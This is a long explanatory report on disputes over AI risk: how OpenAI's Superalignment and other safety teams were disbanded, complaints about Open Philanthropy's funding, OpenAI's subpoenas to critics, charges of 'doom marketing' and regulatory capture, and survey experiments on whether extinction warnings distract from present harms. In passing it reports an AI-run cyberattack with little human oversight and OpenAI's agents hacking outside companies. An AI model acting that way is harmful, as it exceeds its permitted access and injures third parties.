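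Marks applies a test of this kind to himself by asking whether he would be glad for every AI developer to know about his research. If so, he is probably not doing it just to help Anthropic win. He admits that he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of the work involves company secrets and partly because some makes models more commercially valuable. He calls this "maybe a bad sign", which someone who only wanted to defend his employer would be unlikely to admit.

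Outsiders would not have to rely so much on researchers' motives if other people regularly checked the research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. None of them cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample was tiny, one person did all the coding, and the papers were not specifically from AI companies. Allowing for the sample size, Navaie estimated that at most about 28 per cent of such papers would cite such a check. For now, readers have to rely largely on the optimists' own reports to judge whether their methods work.

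## The view that the companies pushed the pessimists aside

While the companies were hiring optimists, many pessimists came to feel that nobody with money or power wanted to hear from them, and some blame the companies. They claim that worried employees lost influence inside the companies and that pessimists outside lost money, access and respectability. These two claims need separate evidence. The evidence about employees comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The complaints about how outsiders were treated are mostly about donors and think tanks, so they could be true even if the companies had little to do with it.

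### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team and aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had already secured, spread over the four years.

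Not all pessimists saw this as a victory. That same month, Shapira argued for a pause in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*. Sutskever and Leike were optimists by the field's standards, since they thought a few years of research at an AI company might be enough. What happened to their team is therefore good evidence of how OpenAI treated worried people, but only indirect evidence of how it treated pessimists.

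The team never got close to the promised 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing power, according to about six people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power…*. It had to rely on OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

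OpenAI had never told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. The promise could have meant 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. On the second reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it dissolved the ten-month-old team in May 2024, but dissolving the team meant that OpenAI would never keep it.

Leike resigned that month, days after Sutskever left. He wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was moving them to other teams. In a farewell that Goldman (2024) quotes, Leike asked his colleagues to "act with the gravitas appropriate for what you're doing" and said he believed they could change the company's culture.

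OpenAI said it wanted these researchers to work within its wider research operation instead of apart from it. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes took this explanation seriously but thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and described an approach that relied more on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theories about future ones. Such testing is real safety work, but OpenAI had set up the team for a different purpose.

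Office politics may also have mattered. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023, and he never returned to work after Altman came back. That left the team without the only member with enough standing to win arguments about its budget. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after that, while another said it had existed from the start. If both accounts are right, the boardroom fight made an existing shortage worse. Kahn's sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing their shares, but Leike made much the same complaint under his own name. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

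### Later departures and disbanded teams

More safety researchers left OpenAI that summer. By late August Fortune (2024) had named eight, including the co-founder John Schulman. A later article in Fortune (2024) reported that around half of the company's safety-focused staff had left. It also reported that employees had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between cautious researchers and the commercial team. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic and Sutskever started his own company, so they still had influence in the industry after losing it at OpenAI.

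In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a brainstorming document about safety with outside researchers, after removing anything sensitive. He also said he had earlier annoyed managers by warning the board that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies. OpenAI denied firing him for raising those concerns.

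OpenAI broke up two more teams after Superalignment. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who advised the company on how ready it and the world were for AGI, resigned because he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. OpenAI divided his AGI Readiness team among other departments. In February 2026 it disbanded its small Mission Alignment team, which explained the company's purpose to staff and the public. A spokesperson described this as routine reorganisation, and the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist".

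Each explanation is plausible, but it is harder to accept all of them because OpenAI closed three teams with missions of this kind in under two years. Fast-growing companies often reorganise, though, and a fair comparison would need to show how many of OpenAI's other teams survived the same period. Concern about risk also remained at the top of the company. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, warned in 2026 about scaling too fast, and his warning applied to OpenAI as well.

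### Yudkowsky's challenge to the main funder

Outside the companies, the main target of complaint is Open Philanthropy, whose grants largely determined which non-profits could grow. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, published in December 2025, Yudkowsky (2025) invited people to refute his version of the complaint. He believed that before ChatGPT, the funder and effective altruists at Oxford had thought AGI was about 30 years away and the chance of AI ruining everything was below 10 per cent. He also thought that these mistaken estimates had determined where the money went, and that the funder had promoted them at the expense of saner views.

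Yudkowsky pointed to two reports by Open Philanthropy staff. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need, partly by comparing AI with the human brain and with evolution, and got a median arrival date of about 2050. Carlsmith later put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at around 5 per cent. Yudkowsky recalled staff telling him in person that views like these would decide MIRI's chances of getting a grant.

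Yudkowsky said he would change his mind if he saw evidence that people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of the chance of ruin had decided where substantial sums went, or that the funder had put its reputation behind such views. Showing that dissenters could speak at meetings or get invited to parties would not be enough. He compared the funder to a passenger on a sinking ship who wears an expensive suit and calmly announces a 10 per cent chance of serious flooding within a week, just as somebody else is getting people to the lifeboats.

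The answers weakened part of Yudkowsky's case. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, ran an exercise in 2017 in which he and other well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute drew their forecasts for AGI. Their eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Five of the eight expected AGI within 17 years, a very different view from the one Yudkowsky had attributed to Oxford. William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, added that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report did.

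Karnofsky also replied in the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. In 2021 he had given transformative AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2060 and at least a 10 per cent chance by 2036. He now thinks it more likely than not by about 2031, and he accepted that his old estimates might count as bad. But he denied that they had led to bad decisions. While he oversaw the funder's work on AI risk, from 2016 to 2022, he spent a lot of time on what it should do if transformative AI were only ten, five or three years away. He also thought that following the advice of people with the shortest timelines would often have made things worse, because many of them wanted less spending on policy.

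Another commenter believed that most of the funder's AI safety money had gone to work on scenarios where AI came sooner and was more dangerous than Yudkowsky described, because staff thought they could make more difference there. A researcher whose group had received money from the funder agreed with Yudkowsky's summary of what the funder believed in 2020. But he remembered a staff member refusing to give him an opinion on a question, so that grantees would not adapt their views to the funder's.

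Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He argued that if a funder tells researchers that AI is probably far off and probably won't kill everyone, it will get papers that do more harm than good, whatever scenarios it has in mind. He suspected that professional forecasters had also told the funder what it wanted to hear. A commenter pointed out that those forecasters had been much further from Yudkowsky's views than the funder was. In 2022 they expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, whereas Cotra's report had predicted runs costing $1 billion by 2025. Yudkowsky said he should change his mind somewhat on this point.

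The exchange also produced some evidence in his favour. One participant recalled a private talk in 2018 where two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that others would conclude that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. Together with MacAskill's recollection, this suggests that the published forecast made AI seem further away than many insiders privately thought. Pessimists who publicly said AI was closer would have looked more extreme than they were.

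### Who could get a grant

According to a participant in the same discussion, Open Philanthropy wrote that it could have given MIRI anything from $500,000 to $1.5 million in 2016 and chose the lowest figure because of the signal it would send. The participant had also heard that academics advising the funder dismissed MIRI as cranks. But Open Philanthropy had not shut MIRI out, since it gave the institute far more the following year, though it gave OpenAI eight times as much.

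The complaints became more serious in 2024. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that MIRI, his own organisation and almost everyone he credited with creating the field could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy. He thought the funder now avoided anyone who might say something strange or embarrass Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune it distributed. Another critic said it was reluctant to support anyone trying to stop the AI companies, and pointed to its leaders' friendships at Anthropic and Moskovitz's investment in the company. Someone who had worked on policy said that Open Philanthropy had tried to block several efforts to explain the danger plainly to policymakers because it considered the people involved too inexperienced, though this had become less common.

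In late 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy work, replied to complaints of this kind. He said that Open Philanthropy turned down most proposals for ordinary reasons, and that most guesses he had seen about its reasons were wrong. He wrote that the frontier companies were "creating enormous risks to humanity", that their precautions were inadequate, and that people at the organisations Open Philanthropy funded criticised the companies too rarely. He added that some of those organisations regularly proposed rules that nearly all the companies opposed.

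Muehlhauser is a counterexample to the claim that pessimists had no say over funding. He ran MIRI before he joined the funder. In 2025 he wrote that, based on his own reasoning, he had believed since 2010 that if anyone built superintelligence under anything like current conditions, everyone would probably die or lose nearly all power. His overall view was less certain because he also gave some weight to other people's opinions.

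His reply doesn't answer the part of the complaint about campaigns to halt AI, since he claimed only to have paid for research and criticism. He said that most of the money went to training people and producing basic knowledge because the funder was so unsure which measures would help. That policy would exclude groups like PauseAI, which protests for a halt, even if nobody at the funder wanted to protect the companies. The donor was also wary of some right-of-centre advocacy, which suggests that it was avoiding controversy in general. According to one participant in the dispute, the funder had directly or indirectly supported almost everybody on Habryka's list as recently as 2022.

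Some opponents of the field have made the opposite complaint. According to *The past and future of AI safety*, rich donors including Moskovitz gave hundreds of millions of dollars to a movement to pause AI research, and the Center for AI Safety, funded by Open Philanthropy, swayed lawmakers with a one-sided story. The paper treats warning of extinction and demanding a pause as the same thing, while the people Open Philanthropy turned down feel that it would fund only the warning.

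### Speaking plainly

Gabriel Alfour blames the field itself for keeping the pessimists' message from politicians. Clearer Thinking, a podcast that interviewed him, describes him as a co-founder of the AI safety start-up Conjecture and an adviser to ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for binding rules on superintelligence. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argued that most politicians and members of the public have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. He wrote that most AI policy organisations behave as if people had already heard the argument and needed persuading, so they worry about looking respectable and keeping to ideas that politicians consider acceptable.

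Before ControlAI began its campaign, many experts warned Alfour that politicians could not listen to talk of extinction, and some advised him to focus on current issues. In little more than a year, he reported, the group briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them backed its campaign. These are his own figures. Lawmakers who agree to a briefing are also probably more open to the idea than others, and signing a statement commits them to little. Still, the support of 112 lawmakers shows that the warning was wrong about Britain.

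Others had noticed the same caution much earlier. A commenter on *AI 35 responsible scaling policies*, a 2023 newsletter, recalled effective altruists in AI governance saying that their more pragmatic colleagues supported strong regulation but were "not allowed to say it", and would support it publicly when the time was right. The commenter had come to think this claim was wrong or at least exaggerated. If the pragmatists did hold back, they made the people who spoke openly look more isolated.

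The word "doomer" has had a similar effect. People use it both for those who are certain that AI will kill everyone and for those who think the risk is too high. Amodei, who had a reputation as a doomer himself, criticised "doomerism" eight months before he called for a slowdown.

People close to the field also use the label "doomer," so the companies did not impose it. Ben Landau-Taylor used it in the title of an essay for Palladium magazine, *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, and a LessWrong commenter noted that Landau-Taylor had long been part of the wider community around the site. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the word in quotation marks and says that "doomer" writings inspired Altman to found OpenAI. It would be hard to measure how much the label harmed the pessimists, but it makes it easier to dismiss a person without discussing how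 likely the danger is.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI's subpoenas to non-profits in 2025 are a much clearer case of a company pressuring outsiders. In October Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small AI policy group, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home during dinner to serve him with one. OpenAI sought his private messages about SB 53, a California bill on AI transparency that Encode had supported. OpenAI also subpoenaed several other non-profits that had criticised it.

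OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that Encode had involved itself in the case by filing a brief supporting Musk's position, and that OpenAI had reason to ask who was funding its critics. Encode said that Musk did not fund it. Kwon's explanation could justify questions about money and Musk, but it is a much weaker justification for requesting messages about a state bill.

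Achiam, who still led Mission Alignment at the time, objected in public, writing that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk. His objection shows that an OpenAI employee could criticise the company openly, even if he thought it risky. Most of the subpoenas' targets, however, had criticised OpenAI's conduct or its restructuring plan and were not calling for an end to AI development. The subpoenas are evidence that OpenAI was willing to put legal pressure on its critics, whether or not they were pessimists.

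### Did the pessimists lose the argument, or stay out of it?

Pessimists might also have lost influence because other people found their arguments weak. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* argues that it would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s to be very confident that AI would improve in a sudden jump, because those who expected one had not dealt with many possible objections. When other researchers later published the case for gradual progress, a number of people changed their minds. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the field has no standard argument or single text for a critic to answer. They wrote this on the website of their company, Mechanize, in reply to people who say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in rejecting the pessimists' arguments.

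The pessimists have a better record on timing. In 2017 Yudkowsky bet at even odds, not entirely seriously, that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. One participant in the discussion of his challenge calculated that the bet would prove a better guide than Cotra's forecast if AI capable of killing everyone and running the economy arrived before 2037, which the participant thought slightly more likely than not. Matthew Barnett, a founder of Mechanize, still thinks around 2050 is a reasonable date for what Cotra was forecasting, AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times faster. Karnofsky has moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's view, but said that few people had made comparably specific forecasts that looked better in hindsight, and that Yudkowsky's statements tended to be vague.

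Some pessimists also withdrew from places where they might have had influence. Yudkowsky wrote that he had not engaged much with Open Philanthropy because he considered it a lost cause. He also disliked the title of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, because he thought it would damage the field's credibility if the date turned out wrong, but he did not complain because he expected to be ignored. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024 after losing trust in its leaders, answered that his team had interviewed Yudkowsky for advice and would probably have changed the title if he had objected. Yudkowsky noted this as a possible mistake.

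Campaigners also faced reluctance within the AI safety field. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how the field mostly worked behind the scenes, through jobs in companies, governments and think tanks. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said her group's protests were often very small because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". The writer Anton Leicht opposed a popular movement because it would associate reasonable organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, told Transformer that academics were suspicious of the field the way people are of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

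By 2025 the pessimists no longer needed the companies or the main funder to reach the public. That September Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. The book argues that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. Its success shows that nobody had kept the pessimists' case from the public, but it doesn't refute the complaints about money, because authors can sell many books and still have no say over grants or company policy.

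The companies also employ people who think catastrophe is quite likely. At Anthropic they include Karnofsky and Carlsmith, and Amodei himself has spoken of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". All three decided that Anthropic should go on building AI, at least for now, so a high estimate evidently doesn't prevent someone from working there. MIRI draws the opposite conclusion from its own, higher estimate. To show that a company had pushed a pessimist aside, it would take a case in which the company dismissed or refused to hire someone for arguing that it should stop, and neither Leike's resignation nor Aschenbrenner's dismissal was about that.

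## The view that talk of catastrophe serves the companies

Amodei has put the chance that AI goes very badly at 25 per cent, yet Anthropic has raised billions of dollars to build it. Many critics conclude that warnings of catastrophe are good for business. They accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", which Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes as hyping products for being so good that they're bad.

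These critics belong to two camps that agree on little else. Researchers and campaigners who study present harms want governments to control the companies more tightly, and think talk of extinction helps the companies avoid that. Opponents of regulation, several of them investors, think the same talk leads to too many rules. Both camps could be right, because they are concerned with different rules. A law could burden small companies and still ignore the harms AI already does.

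### Critics of present harms

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, contrasts the AI companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking. They decided to ask for more research instead of attacking the findings directly, and other industries later copied them. AlgorithmWatch thinks AI executives do the reverse by claiming, on little evidence, that their products could one day end civilisation, which makes discrimination or deepfakes look minor. It doubts that they agreed on this in a secret meeting, and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked.

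*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), argues that extinction is a convenient subject for a company because profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. Either way, the danger costs the company nothing in the near term. But the remedies people propose, including licensing, outside testing or a pause, would cost it money now. Loi and colleagues say they take long-term risks seriously but object to arithmetic in which even a 1 per cent chance of extinction, multiplied by a nearly endless line of future generations, outweighs any harm to people alive today.

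Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, sees the extinction story as a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI companies. She also doubts the credibility of anyone who switches from praising AI to warning about it, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace both the praise and the warnings to a family of ideas they call TESCREAL, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, cosmism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions). They argue that these ideas have roots in eugenics and give AGI a central place in human history. On this reading, promises of paradise and warnings of extinction both make the companies' work sound momentous.

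*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), a guide to this dispute, records the reply that the acronym lumps together quite different ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its supporters believe. The ideas and the companies do share some history, since the founder of MIRI helped DeepMind find its first major investor. But MIRI now wants to shut the industry down, so a shared origin does not show whose interests an idea serves.

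Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that people were once again discussing existential risk while neglecting dangers that exist today. Her example was military AI, which armies already use to kill people. According to the AP's analysis, published by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), she thought Silicon Valley was more comfortable with unproven threats than with arguments about mass surveillance, hacking incidents, or what data centres do to the environment.

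*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues more specifically that AI companies and safety organisations used talk of an arms race and of speculative existential risks to justify tolerating more danger in the systems that armed forces adopt. It also argues that they replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones in doing so. If this is right, talk of catastrophe has made some weapons less safe, which is worse than distracting people from those weapons. But the argument combines two kinds of talk, and fear of falling behind China could lower safety standards even if nobody feared extinction.

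### Opponents of regulation

In his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a well-known comparison between support for AI regulation and support for Prohibition. Baptists supported the American ban on alcohol because they thought drinking did harm, and bootleggers supported it because it made them rich. Andreessen thought the campaign for AI regulation also combined people who sincerely feared AI with people who stood to gain, including chief executives who wanted the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors.

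Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of the leading AI companies that year of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", Futurism reported. In November 2025 Anthropic described a cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. LeCun replied that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would shut out open models, according to The Decoder. In remarks published by the CFA Institute (2026), he said governments should regulate the uses of AI and leave research and development alone.

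David Sacks, another venture capitalist, made the same case from the White House, where he advised President Trump on AI. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A month later, Sacks blamed the public's dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

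Between them, the two camps claim that talk of catastrophe attracts investment, lets companies set the agenda, leads to rules that favour them, and distracts people from present harms. Each of these claims could be true or false regardless of the others.

### Investment and the stock listings

Swoboda and colleagues, seven academics who tested these claims, noted that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion. They found no evidence that warnings of extinction had caused this. ChatGPT was a simpler explanation, because it both attracted investors and alarmed people. Meta, whose leaders play down the danger, has also spent enormous sums on AI. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for a campaigning group, the Future of Life Institute, though readers can check the argument for themselves. The argument does not rule out a smaller effect, because ChatGPT's influence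 was so large that any other would be hard to detect in the totals.

The timing of the warnings in 2026 made critics more suspicious. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* pointed out that within two weeks that June, both companies warned that AI was advancing faster than regulation, released their most powerful models yet, and filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Anthropic suggested a coordinated slowdown days after its filing. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the listing could value the company at nearly a trillion dollars. It also reported Anthropic's argument that without coordination, a slowdown might let the "least cautious" companies catch up. A cynic would add that a slowdown that applies to every company benefits whichever one is ahead when it starts.

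In September the Associated Press asked what the companies stood to gain by warning about their own products. One possible gain was political influence before the midterm elections in November, and Democratic governors were already hurrying to show that they took the warnings seriously. The other was financial, since OpenAI, Anthropic and their investors could profit hugely from listings on a nervous stock market, and a reputation as cautious market leaders would help the companies raise capital first. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the agency that the companies also seemed to want to write their own safety rules.

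Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the investment data firm PitchBook, thought the calls for caution were meant to please investors. He said in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026) that looking like the safest bet would also help the companies with chipmakers and large technology firms such as Nvidia and Google. He thought this would build "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors without any new law. He called it "genius" and said the companies would all make a lot of money.

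An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said that her company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, and that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". Anthropic's answer is accurate but incomplete. The company supported transparency laws well before it planned to go public, but its demands became much stronger in the year it filed to do so. OpenAI could not have given the same answer as easily, because Altman had told Congress in 2025 that requiring government approval would be disastrous.

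The ABC News version of the analysis contains no internal document about the companies' motives, and nobody in it says that a warning persuaded them to invest. The experts inferred motives from timing, but other events happened around the same time, including the hacking of outside companies by OpenAI's agents in July. Altman had also ruled out a listing in 2026, which makes attracting investors to a listing a less likely motive for OpenAI. US law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose serious risks, which would have given their lawyers a separate reason to want candour.

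Some investors think the warnings cost AI companies money. In August, on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, Gavin Baker complained that Amodei was turning the public against AI, encouraging opposition to data centres and making business harder for the whole industry. Amodei answered that the public's hostility was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that no "glitzy marketing campaign" could fix. He wrote that the most accurate criticism of companies like his was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised. Kahn (2026) describes the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* He also cites a report that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $47 billion in May to $65 billion, partly because customers wanted its coding tools, which they can find useful whatever they think about extinction.

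Claims of danger can also cost a company sales. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported that the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, apparently because it feared that the model's hacking skills would reach the wrong people. OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk, and that only trusted testers would get the model's strongest hacking abilities at first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described the companies as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models were not too dangerous.

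The accusation that AI companies use warnings of doom as marketing fits some warnings much better than others. "Our model can find security flaws that experts missed" is a boast as well as a warning, and an investor may well pay more after hearing it. An investor who hears "We may lose control of our models" will mostly expect lawsuits, delays and government intervention. Executives often give both warnings in the same essay.

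### Who sets the agenda

In 2023 an editorial in the journal Nature told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It complained, among other things, that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the discussion and leaving other people out. *Big bang, low bar*, an academic response to the editorial, notes that by November of that year leaders had discussed extinction in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament.

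Swoboda and colleagues replied that many academics, politicians and philanthropists with nothing to sell had also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. They added that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy debates while playing risks down, so money and power probably explain AI executives' access to such debates too. This explains why executives are heard, but not why the discussion turned to extinction. Swoboda and colleagues also found little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. They cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in February 2024 called his company's biased image generator "unacceptable" and took it offline. But a company in the middle of a scandal has to talk about present harms, so the example is weak evidence of which subjects its leaders raise by choice.

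The executives' proposals from 2026 are better evidence for the critics. Axios noted that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all aimed their plans at the few models powerful enough to pose catastrophic or strategic risk. The regulator Amodei proposed could block a model only for dangers of that kind, so it would not help someone who lost a job offer because of biased software. Other laws might protect that person, but the three chief executives had shaped a national debate about regulating AI, and the plans at its centre did not address discrimination, surveillance or working conditions.

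Loi and colleagues point to another kind of influence, a fellowship paid for by Open Philanthropy that placed a staff member, Max Katz, with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's year-long series of forums on AI policy. This shows how people worried about catastrophe gained access to lawmakers. But Open Philanthropy is a donor rather than an AI company, and the official who ran its policy grants thought the AI companies were creating enormous risks to humanity. The critics need to show, rather than assume, that its influence counts as the companies' influence.

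### Rules that favour large companies

Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture in August 2026. He said Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that would slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the laws it had supported exempted companies whose revenue or training spending fell below a threshold, or covered only the most advanced models. He thought Silicon Valley libertarians oversimplified by seeing capture in every regulation, and people elsewhere oversimplified by seeing regulation as a check on corporate power. Sacks was not convinced, and wrote that a "DMV for AI", named after the American offices that issue driving licences, would make models wait for approval while China built without such limits.

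Kahn sided with Amodei, borrowing Stuart Russell's joke that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to obey more rules than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kahn wrote that large restaurant chains probably do find compliance easier, but that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is a little generous to Amodei's argument, because opening a restaurant doesn't require billions of dollars of computing power. Axios noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification, whereas start-ups and open-source developers would face "a much steeper climb".

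Exemptions by size protect a start-up that trains small models, but not a developer that gives away a frontier model. Such a model is called open-weight because anyone can download the numbers that determine its behaviour and run it themselves. Amodei has argued that open-weight models are harder to keep safe, since the developer can no longer revoke access or update the safeguards. For the same reason, no developer could obey an order to withdraw an open-weight model once people had copied it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that companies with closed models stand to benefit if governments examine open ones more closely. The safety argument and the companies' commercial interest support the same policy, so it is hard to tell which motivates a company. However, safety-concerned researchers were making the safety argument by early 2016, when few companies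 had a closed model to protect.

The companies divided over open-weight AI in July 2026, after a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, nearly matched the best American models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight AI. Anthropic did not sign, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called it the most prominent holdout. Amodei said he had "never advocated" for a ban, and in August he said he wanted rules that left room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks. On this issue, the charge fits Anthropic better than it fits Google or OpenAI, although declining to sign the letter falls short of asking for a ban.

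Capture also requires rules that favour the companies, and these are hard to find in the United States. Sacks was advising the president when he accused Anthropic of capturing the government. When the federal government stepped in during the summer of 2026, it restricted or delayed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies might still get favourable rules later, and critics are right to look closely at the details of any certification scheme, but so far the critics have mostly described what could happen rather than what has happened. Each company's actual lobbying is a separate matter from what its leaders say.

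People who fear catastrophe can also worry about companies having too much power over AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known academics to warn about extinction, said in 2023 that control of AI by a few companies was the "number two problem", behind existential risk (Fortune, 2026).

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

The best evidence about the general public comes from three survey experiments reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited 10,800 people online and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first study, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced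 for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to one of four groups. One group saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second saw five about immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation, a third saw five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content.

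Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. The researchers later suspected that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third study they asked all three questions.

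The table shows the average change in ratings among people who read the existential headlines. Asterisks mark results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | +0.28* (scale of 1 to 5) | | +0.25* (1 to 5); +0.31 (1 to 10) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | +0.18* (1 to 5) | | +0.12 (1 to 5); +0.14 (1 to 10) |
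| Likelihood of immediate risks | | +0.36 (1 to 10) | +0.07 (1 to 10) |
| Impact of immediate risks | | −0.42 (1 to 10) | +0.11 (1 to 10) |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risks. The other three rows don show the consistent falls we would expect if the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms. The only fall was in the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. That result narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants in every group of the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

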